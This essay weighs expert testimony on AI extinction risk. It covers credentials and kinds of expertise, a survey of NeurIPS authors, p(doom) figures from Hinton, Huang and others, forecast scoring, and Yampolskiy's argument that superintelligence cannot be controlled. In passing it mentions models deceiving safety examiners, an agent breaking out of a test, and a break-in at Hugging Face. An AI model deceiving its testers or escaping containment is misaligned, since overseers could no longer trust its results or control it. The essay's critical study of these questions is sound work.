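Geoffrey Hinton's remark in Dublin about policy was useful because nobody could have worked out from his credentials where his competence ends. A credential is a public sign of competence that an outsider can check, such as a professorship or a prize. Reputation is what other people believe about someone's competence, and expertise is the competence itself. People who have one of these usually have the others, which makes credentials useful. But Eliezer Yudkowsky has a reputation without academic credentials, and many tenured professors are unknown outside their own field.

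In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave a strict definition of experts as people who hold more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people do, and who can use what they know to answer new questions. This definition is awkward when experts disagree about the main question, because it implies that those who are largely wrong were never experts. Goldman therefore allows a weaker sense, in which an expert is anyone who thoroughly knows the evidence and leading researchers' views of it. Hinton and Yann LeCun could both be experts on extinction risk in the weaker sense. They contradict each other, so they can't both be experts in the strict sense, and nobody can yet say which of them is.

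### Contributory and interactional expertise

A government that has to act now can't wait to see who was right. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2002) proposed looking instead at what people have experience of doing. They began with their own fieldwork, in which a sociologist new to a group of physicists knows too little to ask good questions. In time she can discuss their work in a way that interests them, which Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. She rarely gains contributory expertise, the ability to do original work in the field.

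Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. Collins and Evans's main example, taken from the sociologist Brian Wynne, is the sheep farmers of the Cumbrian fells in northern England, where fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the grazing. The farmers knew the ecology of hill sheep and how rainwater behaved on the fells, and had long farmed beside a nuclear plant, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts who lacked the language to make the scientists listen. AIDS activists in San Francisco got a hearing on medical trials only after they learned to talk like the researchers.

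By the same reasoning, scientists lose authority when they speak outside their specialism. For technical decisions, Collins and Evans group the wider scientific community with the general public. Scientists in neighbouring fields learn about a dispute from simplified accounts, while specialists keep hearing from their opponents, so Collins and Evans expect the specialists to be less certain. AI risk doesn't fit this pattern well. Roman Yampolskiy has worked on the subject for about 15 years and is more certain than almost anybody. Either he is an exception, or specialists in his field face less opposition than physicists do.

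Collins and Evans make some allowance for experience in a related science, which they call referred expertise. The head of a large physics project can't do the work of every team, but she knows from her own research what it takes to get a difficult experiment to work. Hinton made his name by getting neural networks to learn, so he relies largely on referred expertise when he assesses a proposal for controlling them. This expertise has some value because the proposal has to work on the systems he helped to invent, but it has much less value when he talks about treaties.

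### The usual argument and its missing half

When a podcast host or newspaper presents a famous computer scientist as an authority on extinction, the audience can easily reason like this:

1. This person is an expert on AI.
2. Whether AI will cause human extinction is a question about AI.
3. So this person is an expert on whether AI will cause human extinction.

The opening premise is true of Hinton, Russell and many of their critics. The weak point is the phrase "a question about AI". Whether nuclear weapons will destroy civilisation is a question about nuclear weapons. A physicist who designs warheads can say how large an explosion would be, but she has no special knowledge of whether a president would order a launch or how many harvests would fail afterwards.

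Judging the risk of extinction from AI also takes knowledge and skills that a career in machine learning doesn't teach. A researcher may understand today's systems very well and still be poor at forecasting what their successors will do in ten years. People who defend computer networks, power grids and laboratories are better placed to judge whether an escaped system could do lasting damage. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND examined three routes to extinction, none of which falls within computer science.

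Institutions matter as well, because a safety method protects nobody unless companies use it and their staff supervise it properly. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which reports interviews with researchers, suggests that the AI safety field neglects this. One interviewee said that the field doesn't yet accept studies of people as a necessary part of evaluating AI. Interviewees welcomed interdisciplinary meetings, such as those of the association Russell leads, but felt that safety researchers still dominated them because of their "money and presence".

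Diplomats and political scientists know more than engineers about whether governments could agree on limits and enforce them. How much risk to accept for the benefits of AI is a political choice, not a question for experts. Collins and Evans illustrate the difference between having expertise and having a right to a say by imagining that London financiers buy the Cumbrian farms and keep the farmers on as managers. Most of the owners' right to a say about the sheep would pass to the financiers, while the farmers would keep all their knowledge of the sheep. Senator Kennedy was exercising a similar right when he said that even a 1 percent chance of a superior AI species deserved serious attention. He needed an expert to estimate the chance, but he could judge for himself that 1 percent was too much.

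A narrower version of the argument holds. Hinton is an expert on how neural networks learn, and whether training can reliably give a network the goals its makers intended is largely a question about how networks learn. His testimony therefore deserves extra weight on the second of the four steps and on part of the first. The same limits apply to sceptics such as LeCun, whose share of the Turing Award gives his opinion extra weight on what current methods can achieve but gives him no special knowledge of whether societies would recover from losing control.

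### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A listener who can't judge the subject herself may still be able to judge the experts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, credentials, interests and past records, and whether other experts agree with them.

Much of an expert's argument usually consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice can't check. She can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, which is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman warns against reading too much into quick, smooth answers, since a practised debater can produce them without knowing much. A novice can assess more of the case for AI risk than she could in most scientific disputes. She can see why a machine with almost any goal would have a use for more resources, but she needs technical expertise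 to judge whether current training methods produce machines that pursue goals so persistently.

The agreement of other experts counts only so far as they have made up their own minds. Let H be the claim, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that a second expert does. The strength of their joint testimony is the product of two ratios:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

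Suppose the second expert adopts the first one's opinion 80 percent of the time, whether or not it is true. The ratio on the right is then 0.8 / 0.8, or 1, and his agreement adds no evidence. It adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when she is wrong. Someone who hears a colleague's reasons and looks hard for flaws in them also meets this condition, even without working in isolation. This matters when weighing Yoshua Bengio's agreement, because he took much of the argument from others but brought his own knowledge of what neural networks still lacked.

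Goldman treats a credential as a special case of agreement among experts. A university awards a degree or a chair when it is satisfied that the candidate has mastered the field's methods and accepts its basic facts as the existing experts see them. A credential can therefore certify only what the people who award it know. Yampolskiy's colleagues could assess his papers on computer security when they gave him tenure, but no university department knows enough to certify somebody as a judge of the risk of human extinction.

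An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover, since employers and fees are often public. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole discipline shares, because a novice who seeks a second opinion may ask a colleague with the same bias. He suggests that a research community seeking funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders.

He thinks that a person's past record may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice in the year 2000 couldn't have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about such things must know something. This test is hardest to apply to extinction. AI has never caused one, so nobody has a record of predicting them, and if the warning came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. Listeners have to rely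 on how well the same people have predicted smaller things.

Some philosophers doubt that this approach can work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that a novice has little hope of settling a technical dispute herself, but doubts that rating the experts will reliably give her a better justified judgement. The dispute between Hinton and LeCun partly supports this doubt. They shared a prize for related work, so their main credential doesn't favour either man, and each has eminent colleagues on his side. A listener has to rely mostly on the quality of their arguments and their records on smaller predictions.

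### Yampolskiy's "wrong experts"

In his 2021 paper *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy sorts the sceptics into groups. One group, which he calls "Wrong Experts", consists of established AI researchers who work in other branches of the field, such as computer vision, and know little about safety. An expert on cement, he writes, isn't necessarily an expert on where to put a building's emergency exits. He is harsher about commentators from outside computing, and he sees no excuse for people who haven't read the main books on the subject.

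He is right that being skilled at building AI doesn't automatically make someone skilled at judging its dangers. But in comparing the problem to emergency exits, he assumes what is in dispute. Fire safety specialists know more about exits than cement experts do because they have studied many real fires, but nobody has studied a real superintelligence. By his standard, his allies Hinton and Bengio were also the wrong experts when they first gave their warnings, because they had spent their careers on neural networks and came to safety late.

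Yampolskiy applies the standard unevenly. He treats practitioners who disagree with him as the wrong experts, but earlier in the same paper he cites open letters signed by "thousands of leading practitioners" to demonstrate a broad consensus on AI risk. If practitioners lack the relevant expertise, their signatures are weak evidence for his position.

### What Field's survey found

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field quotes the passage on wrong experts and offers data to support it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey.

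Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms included instrumental convergence, the technical name for the third step of the argument, on resources and shutdown. They also included scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Sixty-three percent said they had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 58 percent said the same of scalable oversight. Another 21 percent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but Field's abstract wrongly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it.

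Those figures look less startling beside the answers on machine learning. Forty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Just over half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence.

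Field found that respondents who knew AI safety terms worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. He infers from patterns like this that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The inference is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 percent of the differences in the other. Much of even this small effect may come from a few safety researchers, who know the terms and fear the risk. Field's averages for them are all multiples of one-seventh, allowing for rounding, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. The same pattern among the academics alone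 would be stronger evidence.

Fear could also lead to familiarity, since people who already fear that AI will escape human control have more reason to read about the problem than people who find the idea silly. Or friends or a fellowship might give people both the vocabulary and the fear.

Only one part of Field's survey, an experiment, could have shown that familiarity causes concern, and it didn't. Field randomly assigned each respondent a short text and asked for their opinions before and after reading it. Three of the texts were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary *WIRED* article for comparison. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the reading had any effect. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got that far in the survey, so a longer course of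 reading might still change minds.

The survey suggests that many competent AI researchers have never studied the safety literature. That supports Yampolskiy's description of them, but not his assumption that they would agree with him if they read it. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less about the harder machine-learning concepts than their colleagues did. Still, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so unfamiliarity with the literature didn't mean indifference.

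### Can a field certify its own danger?

If general AI researchers are the wrong experts to judge the risk, AI safety researchers must be the right ones. A sceptic can object that people join that field because they already believe in the danger. Their agreement would then be no more surprising than theologians' agreement that God exists, and it couldn't serve as independent confirmation.

Collins and Evans draw the distinction that the objection relies on. They accept that there are expert astrologers, since drawing up a chart takes skill and beginners do it badly. But they separate whether somebody is good at astrology from whether anyone should consult astrologers about a technical decision. The second question has to be settled first, and astrologers can't settle it by showing that they are skilled.

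Yampolskiy's 2021 paper is open to this objection because he describes sceptics as people who question the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", so the people who hold the belief also decide what counts as doubting it. Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promised to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of the critics. Researchers who treat dissent as a mistake to explain will have difficulty learning from it. Yampolskiy does concede in the earlier paper that evidence about superintelligence is weaker than evidence about existing systems, because nobody can yet test a superintelligence for safety.

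*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), an ethnography of the community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, traces the field to overlapping groups interested in existential risk, the welfare of far-future generations, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, so moral conviction and factual claims become hard to separate. Their account makes the objection more plausible by showing how newcomers could absorb the conclusion along with the training, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

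Defenders can reply that every profession concerned with a risk attracts people who already worry about it. Many people become epidemiologists because they worry about epidemics, and nobody holds this against their findings. Air-accident investigators don't have to be neutral about crashes. These examples show that prior concern doesn't disqualify anyone. But epidemics and crashes happen, so if a specialist in those fields habitually overstates the danger, it eventually becomes clear from the data.

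In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) takes aviation, medicine and nuclear power as models for AI safety but acknowledges the differences. Aircraft designers aim to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. Navaie writes that AI safety researchers can't adopt such a number because they have no record of past failures to calculate it from and no settled list of the ways a system could fail.

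Navaie also examined whether research on AI alignment is independently verified. In a pilot study of ten papers, he found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is very small, and Navaie classified all the papers himself, but even the upper end of his 95 percent confidence interval for the share with independent verification is only 28 percent. He proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, with a scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. The code is meant to leave a research record that outsiders can inspect and challenge, even when some details are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full, but it wouldn't certify any AI system as safe.

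The code would partly address the circularity objection, because an outsider who shares none of the community's beliefs could repeat its experiments. But Navaie mainly criticizes unfounded claims that a system is safe, which he wants researchers to examine as though they were false. Claims that a system is dangerous need the same treatment. Navaie writes that when a model passes a safety test, the pass may itself be evidence that the model is deceiving its examiners. A pass can be weak evidence of safety, but if failing a test makes danger more likely, passing it must make danger less likely, if only slightly. The comparison with astrology would be fair if the field counted both results as signs of danger.

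Collins and Evans exclude astrology partly because its practitioners could contribute nothing to the work of the scientists whom a decision concerns. That reason doesn't apply to AI safety as a whole, whose researchers train and test the same models as other AI researchers, often in the same companies. When they report that an agent broke out of a test, a sceptical engineer can examine the logs. Their results on existing systems therefore deserve the same trust as other technical work. Their agreement about extinction deserves less trust, because no outside result has yet been able to correct it.

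### Four scientists compared

The table applies these distinctions to four of the people who issue the warnings. The entries on interactional expertise are rough judgements, since nobody has tested any of the four.

| | Main credentials | Contributory expertise | Interactional expertise | Matters on which he has no special authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Turing Award, Nobel Prize in Physics, emeritus chair at Toronto | How neural networks learn | AI safety research | Regulation, security, international politics |
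| Stuart Russell | Chair at Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook | AI in general, and the design of machines that are unsure what people want | Policy on autonomous weapons | Pathogens, how companies and states behave |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Tenured associate professorship at Louisville | Computer security, and the confinement and control of AI | Machine learning | Politics, how companies and states behave |
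| Eliezer Yudkowsky | None | The theory of AI safety | Machine learning | Politics, how companies and states behave |

Russell and Yampolskiy have both worked directly on how to control advanced AI, so their research is closer to the question than that of the man with the most famous prizes. Russell also knows much more about the rest of the field than Yampolskiy does. None of the four has contributory expertise in extinction, or in controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers, because nobody has experience of either.

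The circularity objection matters most for Yudkowsky. Anyone who rejects AI safety theory as a field would have to leave his contributory column empty, while Hinton's entry would stand. Yudkowsky's admirers could compare him to the Cumbrian farmers, who were experts without certificates. He has certainly contributed to his field. He coined "coherent extrapolated volition", one of the terms in Field's survey, for the idea that an AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. But the farmers had spent years working with sheep, and could see they were wrong when an animal fell ill. Yudkowsky's experience is mostly of arguments about machines that don't exist yet, which gives him a less reliable way to discover his mistakes.

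### The same argument with and without a famous name

An argument for the danger of AI is no more valid when a Nobel laureate with Hinton's career signs it than when it is anonymous, but the signature may still give readers more reason to believe the conclusion. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks why anyone should assume that an expert's judgement is evidence for what the expert believes. A reasonable answer is that it is evidence when the expert would probably have noticed if the claim were false.

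How much the laureate's signature adds to the letter's credibility depends on the claim. The letter repeats Hinton's point that copies of a digital model can pool what they learn. The signature gives readers who can't check this good reason to believe it, because a man who has trained neural networks for decades would know if it were wrong. The letter also calculates how long a person would need to read out the contents of such a model, but the signature adds nothing there because readers can redo the sum. The letter also predicts that governments will fail to agree on controls, and the laureate is no more likely than any other well-informed person to notice a mistake in that prediction.

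The laureate's name also gives a busy reader a reason to read the letter, and makes it less likely to contain an elementary technical mistake that any specialist would catch but she would miss. She may count that in the letter's favour even after she has followed every step she can. But she should attribute it to the laureate's decades of research rather than his prize, since Hinton would know just as much about neural networks if the Nobel committee had chosen somebody else in 2024.

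## Probabilities of extinction: what a scientist's number is worth

Geoffrey Hinton usually warns of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

In September 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, about Hinton's figure. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Huang answered that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. He added that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied in the *Guardian* on 13 October. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Hinton denied predicting anything specific and said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance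 of crashing. Common Dreams quotes him as explaining that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk."

Huang made two separate complaints, one about forecasters' records and one about their reasons for the numbers they give. A forecaster can have an excellent record and still make up a number, or have a poor record and good reasons for his next forecast.

### Frequencies, models and beliefs

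When an insurer gives a driver a 4 percent chance of making a claim this year, that figure is a frequency measured from the claims of thousands of similar drivers. An engineer estimating the chance that a reactor's cooling system will fail may never have seen one fail, so she builds a model that uses the measured failure rates of the pumps and valves to calculate how often enough of them would fail together. The accuracy of her estimate depends on those rates and on her assumptions about how the parts affect each other.

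A percentage can also express a degree of belief, or how confident someone is. Someone who is 10 percent confident that an event will happen should consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it does. This test doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money.

Hinton's figure is a degree of belief, and he has never claimed otherwise. In a television interview in April 2025, he called it "a wild guess" and said only that the chance was above 1 percent and below 99 (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* describes it as "a gut feeling". So Huang was right that no research had produced the number. But some guesses are better founded than others. A doctor's guess that a patient with odd symptoms will probably recover is worth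 more than a hospital porter's, even if she has no statistics for that illness.

Huang told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He didn't get that number from a frequency or a model either. The early date makes it much easier to defend than a claim about the whole future would be. When the podcaster Joe Rogan had earlier asked him about Elon Musk's figure of 20 percent, which had no such date, Huang gave no direct answer, according to Kundu's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits he doesn't know if AI will eventually*. By "0%", Huang presumably meant "negligible". A literal zero is as bold as a probability can be, because under the rules for updating beliefs no evidence could ever raise it.

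In Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Hinton answered that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed. That is a good reply to Huang's figure of zero, but it also applies to a figure of 10 percent.

### What the figures are about

Hinton has given roughly the same number for different events. In April 2025 it was the chance of AI taking over. That July, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reported it as a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. By March 2026 it was the chance of extinction once superintelligence exists, according to Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (2026). Reporters also differ on what Huang was rejecting. Scribner calls it societal collapse, while Constantin calls it the end of humanity.

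He made his most alarming statement about the risk in September 2026, when a BBC presenter asked him about a chance above 10 percent that AI would kill all humans within a decade. He said that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. The presenter had supplied both the percentage and the deadline.

These events can't all be equally likely. AI can't kill everyone after taking over unless it first takes over, so

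P(extinction by takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover).

If an AI takeover and human extinction from one each have a probability of 15 percent, a takeover is certain to kill everyone. Hinton's range is wide enough to avoid the contradiction (a 20 percent chance of a takeover and an even chance that it is fatal gives 10 percent), but he doesn't seem to have calculated it this way. He said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50 percent, and that he quoted 10 to 20 percent to allow for colleagues who thought the danger smaller. That figure already includes their opinions, so citing them as support for it would count them twice.

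The differences between people are also smaller than they look, because they are often answering different questions.

| | Figure | Event | Time span | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, on the BBC | About 10 percent | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9 percent | Human extinction | A hundred years | Somebody builds superintelligence |
| Nate Soares | Over 90 percent | Human extinction | None stated | The world doesn't change course |
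| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01 percent | Human extinction | None stated | Engineers add safeguards as they go |
| Jensen Huang | 0 percent | The end of the world | By 2030 | None stated |

Yampolskiy's hundred years came from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who suggested it in 2024 when Yampolskiy asked what period the question covered.

Someone could agree with Soares and still give Hinton's number. Suppose she thinks extinction is 95 percent likely if the companies carry on and 1 percent likely if governments stop them, and she sees an 85 percent chance that governments will. Her overall figure is 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.01, or about 15 percent. Hinton's recent remarks fit this pattern. In News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, he says his number also means that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports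 what he expects if they fail to make AI care about them. The two statements are compatible, though headlines make them sound like a change of mind.

LeCun thinks people will make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by improving each design in turn, so he would reject Soares's 90 percent even as an estimate for a world that continues on its current course.

Hinton told an audience in Vienna that there are deniers who put the probability at zero, doomers who put it at 99 percent, and "reasonable people" like him in between. Falling between the two is weak evidence that an estimate is reasonable, because Hinton's would be no better or worse founded if the doomers all moved to 30 percent.

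### The bus argument

Written out in full, Hinton's comparison needs four premises:

1. The chance that advanced AI will kill everyone is around 10 percent.
2. Nobody should take a 10 percent chance of so great a loss without an enormous gain in return.
3. People can stay off the bus, by stopping or slowing the development of AI.
4. Staying off costs much less than the danger it avoids.

So people should stay off, at least until somebody has repaired the brakes.

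In the bus example, assume a crash would certainly kill the passenger, she values her life at 10 million dollars (roughly what American regulators assume when they evaluate safety rules), and a taxi would cost her 20 dollars more. At a 10 percent risk, boarding the bus has an expected cost of 0.1 × 10,000,000, or 1 million dollars, so she should take the taxi. If the 10 percent figure was exaggerated a thousandfold, the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the expected cost is 1,000 dollars, so she should still take the taxi. She should board the bus only if the risk is below 20 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 500,000. Huang's complaint about unscientific numbers would therefore hardly matter to her decision.

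The exact probability of extinction matters more when precautions could do great harm, as they may with AI. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would also delay medical advances that could save 3 million lives a year, about one in twenty of all deaths. The delay would then lead to 30 million deaths that could have been prevented. If we count only the 8.2 billion or so people alive today, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who accepts Hinton's 10 percent should therefore agree to the delay if she thinks ten years of research would remove even a twentieth of the danger. She should refuse if she accepts LeCun's figure, because it is already below 0.4 percent.

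The 3 million is invented, but the calculation shows that the choice depends on how much staying off lowers the risk, which the comparison leaves out. A passenger who takes a taxi removes her own risk entirely, whereas a country that stops building AI while its rivals continue may give up all the benefits and lower the risk very little. Boarding can also be sensible despite the danger. A man having a heart attack, for example, should get into the ambulance even if it has a 10 percent chance of crashing.

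The source of the 10 percent is also a problem. The passenger has presumably heard it from somebody who knows how often such buses crash. Forecasters call a person calibrated if the events she gives a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten, and nobody can check whether Hinton is calibrated about extinction. His own defence makes this worse. If "10 percent" only means that the risk is serious, he can't also use it in the first premise, where it has to mean something like one in ten. He can fairly reply that a rough figure is enough. That is true if the real figure is 3 percent, but much less clear if it is 0.03 percent.

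The argument also works for any disaster that somebody fears. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, Walter Wagner and another opponent sued to stop it because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Wagner later told a television interviewer that the chance was about one in two. If his number is used as the first premise, the argument implies that the collider should never have opened. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been producing equally violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the earth or other bodies. Nobody has comparable evidence that superintelligence is safe, and the Hugging Face break-in gives some reason to expect trouble. The bus argument is therefore better for AI than it was for the collider, but only because there are better reasons for the number, and listeners should ask for those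 reasons.

### Are the numbers any use to governments?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they examine the ways to make such an estimate. One is to count similar cases, as insurers do, but there are none. A pessimist can pick the species that humans have driven to extinction and an optimist can pick past technologies, none of which has killed everyone, so the answer depends on the comparison chosen. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how objects move and can count craters, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI would destroy humanity.

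That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue nobody has shown to work for questions like this. They point to a forecasting tournament in which the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on short-range questions, put it at 0.38 percent. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do must give them reasons they can examine, not a stranger's gut feeling.

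Defenders of the numbers can fairly reply that governments can't avoid estimating the risk. A minister who does nothing about a risk is treating it as small, whether or not she writes a figure down, and a written figure at least lets other people argue with it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that she should choose policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible, such as better defences against hackers. This is sound advice about modest measures, but it doesn't help her decide on a drastic one such as a ban on superintelligence. A ban makes sense only if the danger isn't negligible, so she has to form a view on the question they advise her to leave alone.

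Another reply relies on research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that some people's personal probabilities about wars and elections are consistently better than chance, even though no two wars are alike. But most of the questions in his tournaments had answers within about a year, and the forecasters could learn from their mistakes, which nobody has been able to do with predictions of extinction.

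Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should use 10 or 20 percent in a cost-benefit calculation as if someone had measured it. But their argument doesn't support Huang, because unreliable estimates may be too low as easily as too high.

### Hinton's record as a forecaster

When Huang attacked Hinton's predictions, he pointed to one that had failed. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he cited Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Hinton gave that advice at a 2016 conference in Toronto, where he said it was completely obvious that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

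Both deadlines have passed. In *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), Steve Lohr of the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had over 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. Deena Mousa, in *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025), found that American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology. In *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, 董 reports Huang's explanation that AI takes over tasks while the purpose of the job remains. Hospitals that use AI can handle more cases and earn more, so they want more radiologists.

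Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is partly fair, because programs have become very good at spotting many individual conditions on a scan, and he was qualified to forecast that. But "stop training radiologists" was advice about hospital staffing, which also depends on insurers, the law and everything else that radiologists do. Timing also matters to people choosing a career, and a student who took his advice in 2016 would have passed up one of the best-paid jobs in medicine.

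The mistake is relevant to his larger warning because he inferred what society would do with a network from what the network could do. A forecast of extinction requires several inferences of that kind.

Still, Huang's "all" is false. Hinton insisted for decades that neural networks would work when most of his colleagues had given up on them. In 2012 he and two students proved it by winning the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, with a network trained on two Nvidia graphics cards. His errors have not all been alarmist, either. He once expected no human-level machine before 2070, and he now thinks that was much too late. A proper record would list every dated forecast he has made, but critics and admirers both tend to quote the ones they remember.

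Huang also told Klein that the track record of AI doomers in general is "literally horrible". Most of their warnings have no date, so they can't have failed yet, and the doomers deserve no credit for that.

### Scoring a forecast

A dated forecast with a probability can get a mark. The usual method comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Hinton gave no percentage for his radiology forecast, but suppose he had said it was 90 percent likely to come true within five years and a doubter had said 20 percent. Since it didn't, Hinton would have scored 0.81 and the doubter 0.04. One result may be luck, but their average scores over 50 forecasts would show which of them was the better forecaster.

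The same scoring method can be applied to forecasts of extinction within ten years, with one forecaster at 10 percent and another at 0.01 percent. If humanity survives, they score 0.01 and 0.00000001 respectively. The sceptic wins by about a hundredth of a point, and would usually have won even if 10 percent had been exactly right, because an event with a 10 percent probability doesn't happen nine times out of ten. Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now give the pessimist about a 47 percent chance of being right.

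In his *Guardian* interview of October 2026, Hinton also predicted an AI "Chernobyl" in late 2026 or in 2027, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*. He meant an attack using AI that causes a massive power failure or puts the financial system out of action for a week. This prediction is easier to check than a probability of extinction, because anyone will be able to see by the end of 2027 whether such an attack has happened.

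Even this forecast is hard to score, because he attached no probability to it and news reports differ on what he said. In Mediafax's report, he says the attack will come and cause a massive blackout. In the Hungarian news site 444's report, he says it may come and cause a worldwide one. If "will" means 90 percent and no attack happens in 2027, his squared-error penalty is 0.81. If "may" means 30 percent, the penalty is 0.09. He also expects that people would recover from such an attack, and hopes it would bring their leaders to their senses. So a failed forecast would be a reason to distrust his sense of how fast the danger is growing, but a successful one would be much weaker evidence about whether AI can kill everybody.

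Yampolskiy has come close to giving a date of his own. On The Great Simplification, he recalled a conference where he compared climate change with AI and put the AI danger "in two, three years". Later in the interview, he said he didn't know how long it would take for self-improving AI to "fully blow up".

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy puts the probability of extinction at 99.9 percent to express his claim that controlling advanced AI is as impossible as perpetual motion. He doesn't claim to have reached the figure by weighing evidence, and he told Nate Hagens that the individual nines aren't connected to any property of an AI model.

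He set out his reasoning in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. To control a system, he argues, people must be able to predict what it will do, understand why it does it, and verify that it will stay within its limits. He argues that they can do none of these with a system more intelligent than they are. If they could predict its every decision, they would be as intelligent as it is. A complete explanation of its decisions would be too long for anyone to follow, and a short one would leave things out. Verification is limited because, as the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953, no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, and because any program that checked the system would also need checking.

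He also poses a logical puzzle. An owner tells an obedient machine, "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told, so the owner isn't fully in control either way.

His practical example is more persuasive. Someone who tests a program for booking flights knows what errors to look for, such as a flight that leaves after the date the traveller needs to arrive. Nobody could list the errors to look for in a machine that invents new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent.

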